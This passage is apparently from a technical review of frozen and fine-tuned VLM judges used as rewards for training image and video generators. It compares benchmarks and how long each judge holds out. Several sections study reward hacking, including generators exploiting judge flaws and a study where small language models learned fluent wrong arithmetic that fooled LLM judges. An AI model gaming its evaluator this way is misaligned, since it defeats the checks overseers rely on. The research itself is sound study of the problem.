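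One of the two images is a reference. Before reinforcement learning, the generator makes several images for each prompt, and the judge compares them to choose the best as the reference. New images then earn a high reward only if the judge rates them above it. RewardDance was also trained to explain its answers, using explanations written by a stronger VLM. It gives the verdict first, so reinforcement learning can use the probability of "yes" without waiting for the explanation.

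LLaVA-Reward, by contrast, produces no text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that long scoring instructions are slow and that labels such as "good" and "bad" are too coarse for images of similar quality. They started from Phi-3.5-vision, a VLM with 4.2 billion parameters, and kept the weights of its image encoder and language model fixed. They trained a small connecting layer, a new reward head and a set of LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the fixed ones. Each aspect, such as safety or visual artefacts, has its own adapter.

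LLaVA-Reward's fine-tuning leaves most of the pretrained weights intact, and removing the adapter restores the original language model. But while the adapter is in place, it changes the activations that the reward head uses, so LLaVA-Reward is a dedicated reward model rather than a frozen judge.

### How much accuracy does the training add?

Fine-tuning brings a large gain in agreement with people on HPSv3's own test pairs. CLIP similarity without fine-tuning agreed with people on 48.6% of pairs, PickScore on 65.6% and HPSv3 on 76.9%. For rankings of 11 image generators by overall quality, the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.30 for CLIP and 0.94 for HPSv3.

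These pairs resemble HPSv3's training data, so they favour it. A more independent test comes from Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. They collected 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks from recent models, with three people judging each pair of generated images. Some of the results, as percentages of agreement with people, are:

| Judge | Trained on preferences | New images | Edited images |
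|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | no | 51.0 | – |
| PickScore | yes | 58.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked to choose | no | 50.4 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probability of "yes" | no | 58.3 | – |
| UnifiedReward | yes | 59.8 | – |
| HPSv3 | yes | 60.2 | – |
| EditReward | yes | – | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, asked to choose | no | 64.1 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5, asked to choose | no | 70.5 | 74.3 |

Hu and colleagues credit preference training with a gain of 9.4 points on new images, from 50.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 59.8% for UnifiedReward, which is built on it. But most of that gain is available without preference training, because using the same VLM's probability of "yes" as the score reaches 58.3%, 1.5 points below UnifiedReward. HPSv3 is only 1.9 points above the "yes" score, and that comparison is inexact because HPSv3 is built on the older Qwen2-VL. Preference training may account for more of the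 gain on edited images, also 9.4 points, but the benchmark has no "yes" probability to compare it with.

The 50.4% result is low partly because the test shows each pair in both orders, so a VLM that always chose the first image would score exactly 50%. A judge that scores each image separately can't favour an image because of its position.

The choice of pairs may also have disadvantaged general VLMs. Before human annotation, the researchers removed pairs on which nine such models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost always agreed. This probably removed many pairs that those models judge correctly, and the researchers applied no similar filter based on the trained scorers.

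EditReward, with a 7-billion-parameter backbone, matches a general VLM more than four times as large on edited images, so it needs much less compute to use in training. On new images, however, the larger general VLM scores higher than every trained scorer in the table. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached 74.4% on new images.

Small trained scorers can also separate images that a general VLM treats as equal. On the safety pairs of another benchmark, MJ-Bench, Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy was 100% with ties excluded but only 35.3% with ties included, apparently because it rated most pairs as equal. The 4.2-billion-parameter LLaVA-Reward scored 92.1% with ties excluded and 55.2% with them included. GPT-4o was still better at detecting visual artefacts, and the comparison doesn't include LLaVA-Reward's base model, Phi-3.5-vision, without the training.

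Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is only a rough guide to how a judge will perform in reinforcement learning. GRPO compares images from a single generator, which are harder to rank. Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs from different generators but only 59.1% of pairs from the same one.

Hu and colleagues found that judges with higher benchmark accuracy also selected better outputs from groups of eight, with correlations above 0.8. But they tested only general VLMs this way, and choosing from eight candidates is very mild optimisation. A judge with a rare flaw, like the painted numerals described earlier, could do well on both the benchmark and the selection test and still fail in a long training run.

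### The erosion hypothesis

The claim that fine-tuning damages a judge comes from *Diffusion-DRF*, which trained a video generator against several judges. The generators trained on PickScore and VideoAlign eventually became worse than the original generator. "A likely explanation", according to the paper, is that turning a foundation model into a narrow scalar predictor "weakens its general video understanding", so the judge relies on superficial cues that the generator learns to produce.

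This is a causal claim, but the paper measures only the final effect, the generator's decline. None of the main experiments tests a judge's understanding before and after fine-tuning, or compares frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same VLM.

The judges also differ in other ways. PickScore is a CLIP model for still images, so fine-tuning could not have destroyed much understanding of video. VideoAlign has 2 billion parameters, while the main frozen judge has 7 billion. On VBench-2.0, a video benchmark, the best result with VideoAlign was 53.55. The frozen judges gave 53.10 at 1 billion parameters, 53.72 at 3 billion and 55.38 at 7 billion. Repeated runs with the 7-billion-parameter judge varied by about 0.26, so the frozen judges closest to VideoAlign in size had no clear advantage over it, even though they had the benefit of many questions about each video.

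In the paper's own experiments, training became unstable in the same way when the frozen 7-billion-parameter VLM judged only whether the video matched the prompt. Fine-tuning had not weakened that VLM, so erosion is unlikely to be the full explanation.

The most direct evidence for lost understanding is a set of heatmaps showing which parts of a video each judge's gradient would change. In the examples, the gradients of VideoAlign, a fine-tuned judge, are spread over irrelevant areas, while the frozen judge's are concentrated on the errors. *Diffusion-DRF* then measures this by adding artificial defects to 200 clips. The defects occupy about 10% of the video and receive 25% of the frozen judge's gradient. The test doesn't include VideoAlign, so there is no matching figure for a fine-tuned judge.

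If dedicated reward models do fail sooner, there are at least three possible reasons. Fine-tuning may overwrite useful pretrained features. It may preserve those features but produce a score that uses only a few of them. Or the preference data may be too narrow to teach a reliable score, however fine-tuning changes the weights.

### Does fine-tuning overwrite pretrained features?

Overwriting has been well studied in image classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training a whole network with training only its last layer. Across ten datasets, training the whole network gave about 2% higher accuracy on familiar kinds of images but 7% lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

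They explained the result with a simple two-layer model:

output = v · (Bx)

Here B turns the input x into features, and v is a new head that starts with arbitrary values. While v is still poor, training also changes B to reduce the error, but only in the directions that the training inputs cover. Inputs in other directions keep their old features, and the head gives wrong outputs for those inputs because it has learned to work with the new features. Training the head first and the rest of the network afterwards greatly reduced the problem.

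A reward model such as HPSv3 seems vulnerable to the same problem. It is a pretrained VLM with a new head, and all its weights are trained together. Reinforcement learning may later push the generator towards images unlike any in the preference data. But Kumar and colleagues studied classifiers, so their result shows only that the mechanism is plausible for reward models.

Work on language models provides closer evidence. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) kept the model's original text output alongside the new reward head and added a text-generation loss during training to preserve the internal features that both use. Its reward models were more accurate on unfamiliar data and less prone to over-optimisation. The reward was still a single number, so a richer score can't explain the improvement. This is the strongest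 support for the idea that fine-tuning overwrites useful pretrained features, although the experiments used text.

The evidence from images is mixed. When Ma and colleagues repeated their training with Qwen2-VL-2B instead of the larger Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy on their test pairs fell from 76.9% to 66.3%. Fine-tuning evidently didn't erase the advantage of a stronger starting model, though some of that advantage may come from size alone. UnifiedReward also shows no loss when judging answers to visual reasoning problems, scoring 55.1% in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* compared with 53.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, its training included visual question answering, which may have protected that skill.

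The SpectraReward experiments offer an indirect test. Huang and colleagues used the likelihood of the prompt as the reward and compared two versions of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, one that was only pretrained and one that was also trained to follow instructions.

| Frozen judge | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, pretrained | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
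| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |

The paper describes the pretrained model as consistently better than the instruction-tuned one, but the two are level on long prompts. The result suggests that further training can slightly weaken the skill a readout depends on. This readout is especially likely to show such a loss because it relies on the captioning skill from pretraining. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and instruction tuning is very different from training on preferences.

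### Does the score use too few features?

A regression head reduces thousands of the VLM's internal numbers to a single score. The VLM may still correctly represent the number of apples in an image, but the head will give that information little weight if counting rarely decided which image people preferred. The scorer would then reward images with the wrong count.

If the regression head itself causes the problem, keeping the text output should help. Wu and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter judge. People then checked whether the trained generator's images showed the main elements of each prompt:

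| Type of fine-tuned judge | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression head | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Probability of "yes", one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Probability of "yes", compared with a reference | 73.0 | 81.6 |

Replacing the regression head added only 0.8 points with one generator and 0.3 with the other, on a test of 240 prompts with no error margins. The reference image helped more with both generators. The regression head therefore doesn't seem to be a major problem in itself.

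This doesn't rule out a narrow score. The probability of "yes" is also a single number, and training on the same comparisons can teach the model to ignore the same things. The frozen yes-or-no judge in *Diffusion-DRF* was unstable, which shows that asking one broad question can be enough to cause instability even when the pretrained weights are unchanged.

Researchers could test the idea more directly by training a small classifier on the internal features of a fine-tuned judge. If the classifier can count apples correctly, the information has survived fine-tuning but the score doesn't reflect it.

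### Are the preference data too narrow?

Many reward models learned from the output of now-outdated generators. Hu and colleagues suggest this is one reason older scorers do poorly on recent images. The VideoAlign researchers make a similar argument about video. Older clips were short and full of glitches, so a model trained on them may miss finer problems and penalise faults that newer generators rarely produce.

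PickScore's accuracy falls from 79.8% on the older HPDv2 dataset to 65.6% on HPDv3, the newer dataset used to train HPSv3. Its preference data can't be the only cause, because CLIP without any preference training falls further, from 65.1% to 48.6%. The newer pairs are evidently harder for CLIP models in general.

Broader data didn't solve the problem for CLIP either. Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the new data, and it reached 63.5% accuracy on the new test pairs, slightly below PickScore. Replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B under the same training conditions raised accuracy by 13.4 points. In this experiment, the choice of pretrained model mattered much more than newer and more varied preference data.

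Some weaknesses also come from pretraining. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP undervalues images with rich detail because it treats anything missing from the prompt as a poorer match. They approximate its score as

CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in the text × information in the image)

Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of them. If the image contains nothing else, the score is 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. If it has another 12 units of texture and background, the score falls to 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.5, even though the image matches the prompt completely.

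One test compared ordinary images that people had preferred with new images made from more detailed prompts. CLIP scored the detailed image higher in only 52.8% of pairs, compared with 71.6% for HPSv2 and 75.4% for PickScore, both fine-tuned CLIP models. ImageReward, built on a similar model called BLIP, scored the detailed image higher in 58.0% of pairs, almost the same as BLIP's 58.3%. Preference training therefore reduced the bias against detailed images in two cases and left it almost unchanged in the third. The test assumes that images from the detailed prompts are better, since people did not judge each pair.

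The same bias affected training. When the researchers optimised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo against plain CLIP similarity, the generator collapsed, and its score from a separate aesthetics model fell from 6.29 to 5.18.

### The case for large fine-tuned judges

RewardDance provides the strongest evidence against the idea that fine-tuning necessarily produces a poor judge. Wu and colleagues trained scorers from VLMs with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each to train two image generators. The table shows each judge's accuracy and the human ratings of the images:

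| Size of judge | Accuracy on its own kind of data (%) | Accuracy on other datasets (%) | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.4 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 65.4 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 74.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 78.4 | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

The last two columns come from people checking the images against the prompts, so they don't depend on the judge's score. The improvement is steady for Seedream and smaller for FLUX, where most of the gain already appears at 2 billion parameters. The method also sends the judge's gradient directly into the generator, which may be the more demanding kind of optimisation. Larger VLMs would be unlikely to make such clearly better scorers if fine-tuning destroyed most of their understanding.

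Accuracy on familiar data predicted these results poorly. The 4-billion-parameter judge was less accurate on such data than the 2-billion-parameter judge but produced a much better Seedream model. Accuracy on other datasets followed the human ratings more closely, which fits the view that a reward model needs to generalise beyond its training data, though a comparison of only five judges is weak evidence.

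Wu and colleagues describe their results as "proving" that large reward models resist hacking. Their evidence is that the rewards became nearly identical during training with small judges but stayed varied with the 26-billion-parameter judge. They take the continued variation to mean that the generator was still exploring and had not settled on one trick.

As with the similar result in *UniWorld-V2*, the spread of rewards is an uncertain measure of hacking. Doubling every score would quadruple the variance without changing the ranking, and a generator can exploit a flaw in the scorer while still producing varied pictures. The human ratings are more convincing, but they were collected only on finished generators, so they don't show whether quality had peaked earlier or would have fallen with more training.

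The experiments also do not test an unmodified VLM as a judge. They show that large fine-tuned judges can be very useful, but the same 26-billion-parameter VLM might have done as well without fine-tuning.

### The missing comparison

The SpectraReward paper reports a partial comparison of frozen and trained judges. Huang and colleagues list four rewards used to train the same generator, BAGEL, with the same algorithm, AlphaGRPO:

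| Reward | Judge | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| HPSv3 | fine-tuned | 83.4 | 78.5 | 77.1 |
| UnifiedReward | fine-tuned | 83.7 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Written score | frozen | 81.7 | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| Many yes-or-no questions | frozen | 85.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |

On GenEval, a frozen judge gave both the best and the worst result, with the fine-tuned judges in between, so the readout seems to have mattered at least as much as the fine-tuning. The frozen judge also had a larger backbone, with 30 billion parameters compared with about 7 billion for the fine-tuned judges.

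A proper test would compare two copies of one VLM, one left unchanged and the other fine-tuned on preference pairs. Both would answer the same question, with the probability of "yes" as the reward. Researchers would train the same generator against each copy with the same algorithm and collect human ratings throughout. If the ratings peaked earlier with the fine-tuned copy, fine-tuning would be the cause.

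Further versions could show why. Training only a new head on an unchanged VLM should help if overwriting is the problem. Separate scores for several aspects should help if a single score uses too few features, and a wider range of images should help if the data are too narrow. Without using a generator, researchers could also ask the original and fine-tuned copies the same ordinary questions about images, such as how many objects are present or where they are, to see whether fine-tuning had made the answers worse.

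## Does a frozen judge hold out longer when both kinds are optimised against?

*Diffusion-DRF* provides the most direct test of how long a judge holds out. It trained one video generator separately against several judges, including two dedicated reward models and two versions of the same frozen VLM, and measured video quality during training. Training against the more elaborate frozen judge kept improving the generator for about three times as many steps as training against the better reward model. The simpler frozen judge became unstable just as the reward models had, so freezing the weights was not enough to prevent instability.

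### Training a video generator through a frozen VLM

The generator is Wan2.1-1.3B, an open text-to-video model, and the main frozen judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each caption, the generator makes a 49-frame clip. The VLM receives ten of those frames and a set of questions. Some questions are about whether the clip shows a particular thing the caption describes. Others are about physical plausibility and visual quality, and for these the VLM also receives ten frames from a real clip with the same caption.

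The VLM doesn't write any answers while the generator trains. Before training, it wrote one target answer to each question, made up of "Yes" and an explanation of about 50 tokens. The reward is the likelihood of that fixed text given the new clip. If the target answers contain N tokens in all, training minimises

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | clip, question, earlier tokens of the target)

This resembles the prompt-likelihood readout, with written answers in place of the prompt. Suppose a target answer is "Yes, the dog catches the ball", but the dog in the generated clip misses it. The VLM might still give "Yes" a probability of 0.8 but "catches" only 0.1. The two tokens add 0.22 and 2.30 to the sum, so the loss mostly reflects the missed catch.

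The gradient of this loss passes back through the VLM, the video decoder and the last four of 25 denoising steps, but updates only the generator's weights. The researchers also used the two reward models, PickScore and VideoAlign, as differentiable rewards. The generator was therefore optimised against each judge using that judge's own gradients, which may be the harder test.

The simpler frozen judge, Vanilla-DRF, is the same VLM prompted with a single question, "Does this video match the prompt?" Its reward is the log-probability of "Yes". It uses no explanations or real clips.

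### Scores at the best checkpoint

The researchers tested each generator on VBench-2.0, which groups 18 measures of video quality into five areas and averages the area scores. They evaluated several checkpoints from each run and reported the best one.

| Reward | Kind of judge | Overall | Creativity | Physics | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 52.99 | 53.79 | 48.40 | 58.6 |
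| PickScore | dedicated | 49.62 | 35.97 | 51.13 | 29.5 |
| VideoAlign | dedicated | 53.55 | 49.64 | 54.26 | 52.4 |
| Vanilla-DRF | frozen, one question | 53.70 | 52.70 | 55.61 | – |
| Full method | frozen, many questions | 55.38 | 54.58 | 56.85 | 64.4 |

Even the best checkpoint trained on PickScore scored lower overall than the original generator, but only because of creativity, the area that includes diversity. Creativity fell by 17.8 points, which lowered the average by 3.6 points, while the other four areas together improved slightly. The generator had apparently drifted towards videos that looked alike, much as the image generators of Clark and colleagues did.

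Training on VideoAlign had the same effect in a milder form, raising physics by 5.9 points and lowering creativity by 4.2. More than half of the full method's 1.83-point lead over VideoAlign comes from creativity, and only about half a point from physics. At the best checkpoints, then, the frozen judge's main advantage was that the generator kept its variety.

The paper describes the single-question judge as already better than VideoAlign by a significant margin, but the margin in the table is 0.15 points, less than the variation between repeated runs.

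### How long each judge lasted

With PickScore as the reward, the VBench-2.0 score fell early and dropped far below its starting point. With VideoAlign, it peaked at about step 500 and then gradually declined. The full method reached its best checkpoint at about step 1,500 and remained usable until about step 3,000, then collapsed too.

The instability of Vanilla-DRF is the most informative result. Its frozen VLM had the same weights as the full method's, yet only the full method remained stable. That stability must therefore depend at least partly on how the researchers used the VLM.

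The curves track video quality, not each judge's own score, so a fall in quality could come from ordinary training instability instead of over-optimisation. The videos give some reason to suspect exploitation. In one test, the researchers trained the generator on a single prompt for 100 steps with each judge. In their examples, PickScore and VideoAlign caused unrequested style changes or visible distortion, while the full method corrected the content without either.

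Training steps are also an uncertain measure of how long a judge holds out. Gao and colleagues instead plotted quality against how far the policy had moved. A judge that moves the generator more slowly will seem to last longer when quality is plotted against steps. Slower movement can't explain everything here, though, because a slower run along the same curve would peak later but at the same height, and the full method peaked almost two points higher than VideoAlign.

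The step counts probably don't carry over to other set-ups either. The researchers note that earlier methods for tuning video generators, including VideoAlign's, tend to collapse in fewer than 200 steps, but their own VideoAlign run peaked at 500 steps.

### What else differed between the judges

The reward models and the full method differ in much more than fine-tuning. VideoAlign is also smaller than the main frozen judge, with 2 billion parameters against 7 billion, and the frozen judges closer to its size did not clearly outperform it.

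The full method also had real clips to compare against, which VideoAlign did not. Without them, the method scored 53.15, slightly below VideoAlign. Liu and colleagues also built VideoAlign to score visual quality, motion and match to the prompt separately before adding up the scores, so it isn't a pure example of a single-criterion judge.

At the chosen checkpoints, the full method had used 158 GPU-hours, 3.2 times the 50 used by the VideoAlign run. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of steps, since one step took about 24 seconds with the frozen judge and 22.5 with VideoAlign. The extra computing time doesn't explain the gap in quality, because training longer on VideoAlign made the generator worse. A run of Flow-GRPO on the same generator used slightly more compute than the full method and reached only 50.64.

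The researchers ran the full method three times, with scores from 55.22 to 55.72, and each alternative once. The full method's lead over VideoAlign is large compared with that spread, but VideoAlign's single run could have been unlucky. VBench-2.0 also relies partly on general VLMs as evaluators, which may miss some of the same flaws as the frozen judge.

A human study gives more independent evidence for only part of the claim. Sixteen people each made 600 blind comparisons between a video from the full method and one from the original generator. They preferred the full method in 29% of comparisons and the original in 17%, and called the rest ties. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference runs from 5 to 19 points. The instructions concerned fidelity to the prompt, so the study doesn't measure visual quality, and nobody compared the full method with VideoAlign or PickScore.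 The study shows that training against this frozen judge improved the generator, but not that training against a reward model would have done worse.

A second generator, CogVideoX, also improved with the full method, from 49.52 to 51.89. That experiment had no reward model for comparison.

### Does a stronger frozen judge last longer?

If stronger judges last longer however they were trained, the difference in size between VideoAlign and the frozen VLM could explain much of the difference in how long they last. An experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* makes this plausible. Wang (2026) trained small language models to solve school arithmetic problems, with frozen language models as judges. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. It was asked whether the final answer was right, and the reward came from its relative confidence in "Yes"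 and "No". This setup closely resembles Vanilla-DRF applied to text, except that training used GRPO instead of the judge's gradient.

Wang measured how far training had exploited each judge by looking at its acceptance of wrong answers. If a judge accepts a share F₀ of them before training and F later, the fooled fraction is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

A judge that accepted 26.5% of wrong answers at the start and 86% later has h = 0.81, which means that training had found a way past about four fifths of its original resistance. For the smaller of the two trained models, which has 0.5 billion parameters, some of the results were:

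| Frozen judge | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 | Steps until h reached 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 17 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 49 |

Every one of these judges accepted more answers after training, but the model didn't solve more problems under any of them. The weakest judge accepted almost all of the model's answers, even though almost all of them were wrong. A typical exploit was a fluent solution with one bad step. One answer from the larger trained model added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge still gave it a reward of 0.82.

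Part of the lack of improvement isn't due to the judges, because the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy didn't rise detectably even when Wang rewarded it for actually correct answers. But its accuracy didn't collapse under that reward, and the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused the steep falls in the table.

In a comparison of two frozen Qwen judges with the same readout, moving from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters nearly tripled the time before training had substantially fooled the judge. VideoAlign peaked at step 500 and the full method at step 1,500, which is about the same factor, so a difference in judge strength could in principle explain that gap without any contribution from freezing. The Qwen result comes from tiny models on one kind of problem, and its numbers don't transfer to video, but it does show that a judge's size can be closely linked to how long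 it holds out.

Size is not a reliable guide across model families, however. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge was fooled as quickly as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. A judge's initial ability to score correct answers above wrong ones better predicted how badly training eventually fooled it. Judges that started out better at this tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of judge and trained model. There were too few data to establish the same link for how quickly judges were fooled.

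### Dedicated and frozen judges for still images

Huang and colleagues' earlier comparison of four rewards for BAGEL shows a similar pattern for still images, although it measures only the finished generator. On GenEval, the frozen judge that gave written scores did worse than both dedicated reward models, while the one that answered many separate questions beat them by one to two points. SpectraReward's much larger lead isn't comparable because it was obtained with a different training algorithm, and the paper reports no run of either dedicated reward model with that algorithm.

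### The same VLM before and after fine-tuning

The strongest evidence for fine-tuning comes from *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained an image-editing generator against a VLM and against a fine-tuned copy of it. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA adapters on about 70,000 editing examples, using scores and written reasons from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as training targets. The resulting judge, also called EditScore, still writes its reasoning and then a score from 0 to 25 instead of using a regression head.

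They then trained OmniGen2, an open image generator and editor, using Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty and each judge as the reward. GEdit-Bench scores edits out of 10 and ImgEdit-Bench out of 5.

| Judge used in training | Fine-tuned to score edits | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | no | 6.22 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | no | 6.42 | 3.60 |
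| GPT-4.1 | no | 6.73 | 3.66 |
| EditScore, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | yes | 6.68 | 3.63 |
| EditScore, from Qwen3-VL-8B | yes | 6.89 | 3.62 |

The editor became slightly worse when optimised against the unmodified 7-billion-parameter VLM. Its score for following instructions rose from 6.72 to 6.87, but its score for visual quality fell from 7.20 to 6.86. Both scores improved when the editor was optimised against a fine-tuned copy of the same VLM. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning generally ruins a VLM's usefulness as a judge.

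Luo and colleagues conclude that even the largest open VLMs fail to give an effective learning signal, but their results for the 72-billion-parameter model are better than that suggests. Training with it raised the GEdit-Bench score by 0.14 and nearly matched EditScore on ImgEdit-Bench, at 3.60 against 3.63. However, they report that this training was unstable, and EditScore's advantage on GEdit-Bench is statistically clear.

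GPT-4.1 is also a general model without fine-tuning for this task, yet as a direct reward it slightly outperformed the EditScore model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The open VLMs therefore seem to have failed because they judge edits poorly, not because they were frozen. Fine-tuning transferred much of GPT-4.1's skill to a model small enough to query hundreds of times per training step.

The readout also differed. EditScore's reward was the average of four separately sampled written scores, and the results list no such averaging for the frozen Qwen models. Averaging raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter EditScore from 65.9% to 72.7% on a benchmark of 3,072 human preferences. The frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 43.2% on the same benchmark, which is worse than guessing, probably in large part because tied scores count as errors.

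The frozen judge might have worked with a readout that avoids ties. In the *UniWorld-V2* experiments, training an editor on expected scores from a frozen 7-billion-parameter VLM did improve it, although the editor and training algorithm were different.

The comparison is also somewhat circular, because GEdit-Bench scores usually come from GPT-4.1, whose judgments EditScore had learned to imitate. Another test used EmuEdit, a third set of editing tasks, and replaced GPT-4.1 with CLIP and another image model, DINO. The editor trained on EditScore again did better than the one trained on the 72-billion-parameter VLM, but only on measures of how much of the original image survives, which also favour an editor that makes only small changes. The match between the edited image and its description hardly changed with any judge.

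### Scoring text directly or through a distilled reward model

Language-model research offers a cleaner comparison. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and obtained the reward in two ways from the same small language model, PaLM 2 XS. In the first, PaLM 2 XS compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model of the same size on its choices. In the second, they skipped the reward model and asked PaLM 2 XS to rate each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. They used the expected score as the reward, as *UniWorld-V2* later did for images.

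People preferred the directly trained model's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the version trained through a reward model. In a head-to-head comparison, they chose the directly trained model's summaries 60% of the time. Both judges were the same size and drew on the same knowledge, so neither model scale nor better human data can explain the result. When the reward model was trained on real human preferences, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time.

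Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some of the judge's knowledge may not carry over to the reward model. The reward model also goes "stale" as training moves the summaries away from the examples it learned from. Using a general model directly avoids this second problem.

A third possible explanation is that PaLM 2 XS had to rate one summary at a time instead of choosing between two. The reward model learned from its choices, which agreed with people's only 62.7% of the time, partly because small models tend to favour a summary for its position in the prompt. Rating summaries one at a time avoids that bias. The study also compared only finished models, so the 60% preference doesn't show which reward would have failed first in a longer run.

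Retraining can at least partly fix a stale reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's current outputs. It repeatedly retrains the reward model on its original comparisons, giving more weight to those that best represent what the policy now writes. The policy then reached a higher final reward without any new data, while standard training stagnated. Some of the weakness of dedicated reward models may therefore come from developers leaving them unchanged as the policy changes.

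Avoiding staleness does not make a frozen judge safe either. The judges in Wang's experiments had no preference data to go stale, but training still fooled most of them within a few dozen steps. They already accepted some fluent wrong answers before training, so reinforcement learning only had to make those answers more common.

In its survey of earlier work, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that developers of large language models have since moved towards judges that reason in text. DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with a judge that follows a written rubric, and Kimi K3 uses one that writes its own rubric and ranks answers through a tournament of paired comparisons. Neither choice is a controlled test of which kind of judge holds out longer. DeepSeek's judge also isn't frozen, because the model in training serves as its own judge and changes as it trains.

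## What does feedback on several dimensions change?

In the *Diffusion-DRF* experiments, the same frozen VLM became unstable as a judge when it answered one question about each video, but stayed stable much longer when it answered several. The version with several questions added three things: questions about different aspects of the video, a written explanation with each answer, and, for some questions, a real clip for comparison. Further experiments removed these additions separately, and asking about several aspects achieved little without the other two.

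### From a caption to a set of questions

The training data are real videos with captions. A text-only language model, Qwen2.5-7B, turns each caption into a list of what the video must contain, such as the setting, objects, movement, positions, colours and lighting. It is told to include only what the caption clearly requires or strongly implies. A template then turns the items into questions. If a caption describes a rainy street with a blue motorbike and a white one riding towards the camera, one question might be whether the video fulfils the colour condition "the motorbikes are blue and white".

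These questions cover how well the generated clip matches the prompt, and the VLM answers them from the clip alone. The template tells it to accept anything extra in the video that doesn't conflict with the description.

For physical plausibility, the VLM also receives the real clip. It checks for liquids that flow impossibly, rigid objects that bend, surfaces that change material, movement that violates inertia and objects that pass through each other. For visual quality, it compares the two clips for faults such as blur, flicker, noise and compression artefacts. The real clip shows the VLM how such a scene normally looks and moves, but the generator never receives it as a target to reproduce.

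The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, generates its target answers before training, and for physics and visual quality it bases them on the real clip. The researchers started with 25,000 clips and kept only those for which every answer was "Yes", which left 5,077 clips and 24,252 questions. Each clip has just under five questions on average, and more than half of all the questions are about the match to the prompt. The filter removes clips that the judge seems to misinterpret, but it relies on the judge's own answers to find them.

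In the published templates for physics and visual quality, the question is whether the clip has a defect, so a good clip should get "No". But the paper describes "Yes" as the desired answer and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### What each dimension adds

The researchers trained Wan2.1-1.3B on every combination of the three groups of questions, with explanations in each case. The table shows the overall VBench-2.0 score and three of the five areas that it averages:

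| Questions used in training | Overall | Creativity | Human fidelity | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 52.99 | 53.79 | 80.65 | 48.40 |
| Match | 52.15 | 49.41 | 74.88 | 55.64 |
| Visual quality | 52.45 | 50.53 | 80.22 | 51.28 |
| Physics | 51.81 | 37.04 | 79.46 | 56.28 |
| Match and physics | 53.55 | 50.56 | 75.57 | 55.78 |
| Match and visual quality | 53.92 | 52.34 | 79.02 | 54.65 |
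| Visual quality and physics | 53.20 | 44.50 | 79.02 | 55.64 |
| All three | 55.38 | 54.58 | 80.51 | 56.85 |

Training on any single group of questions made the generator worse overall. With physics questions alone, the physics score rose by almost 8 points but creativity fell by almost 17. One way to avoid physical mistakes is to make simple, similar videos, which the physics questions don't penalise. With match questions alone, human fidelity fell by almost 6 points, probably because a badly drawn person can still satisfy a question about whether a person is present. Using all three groups removed almost all of these losses.

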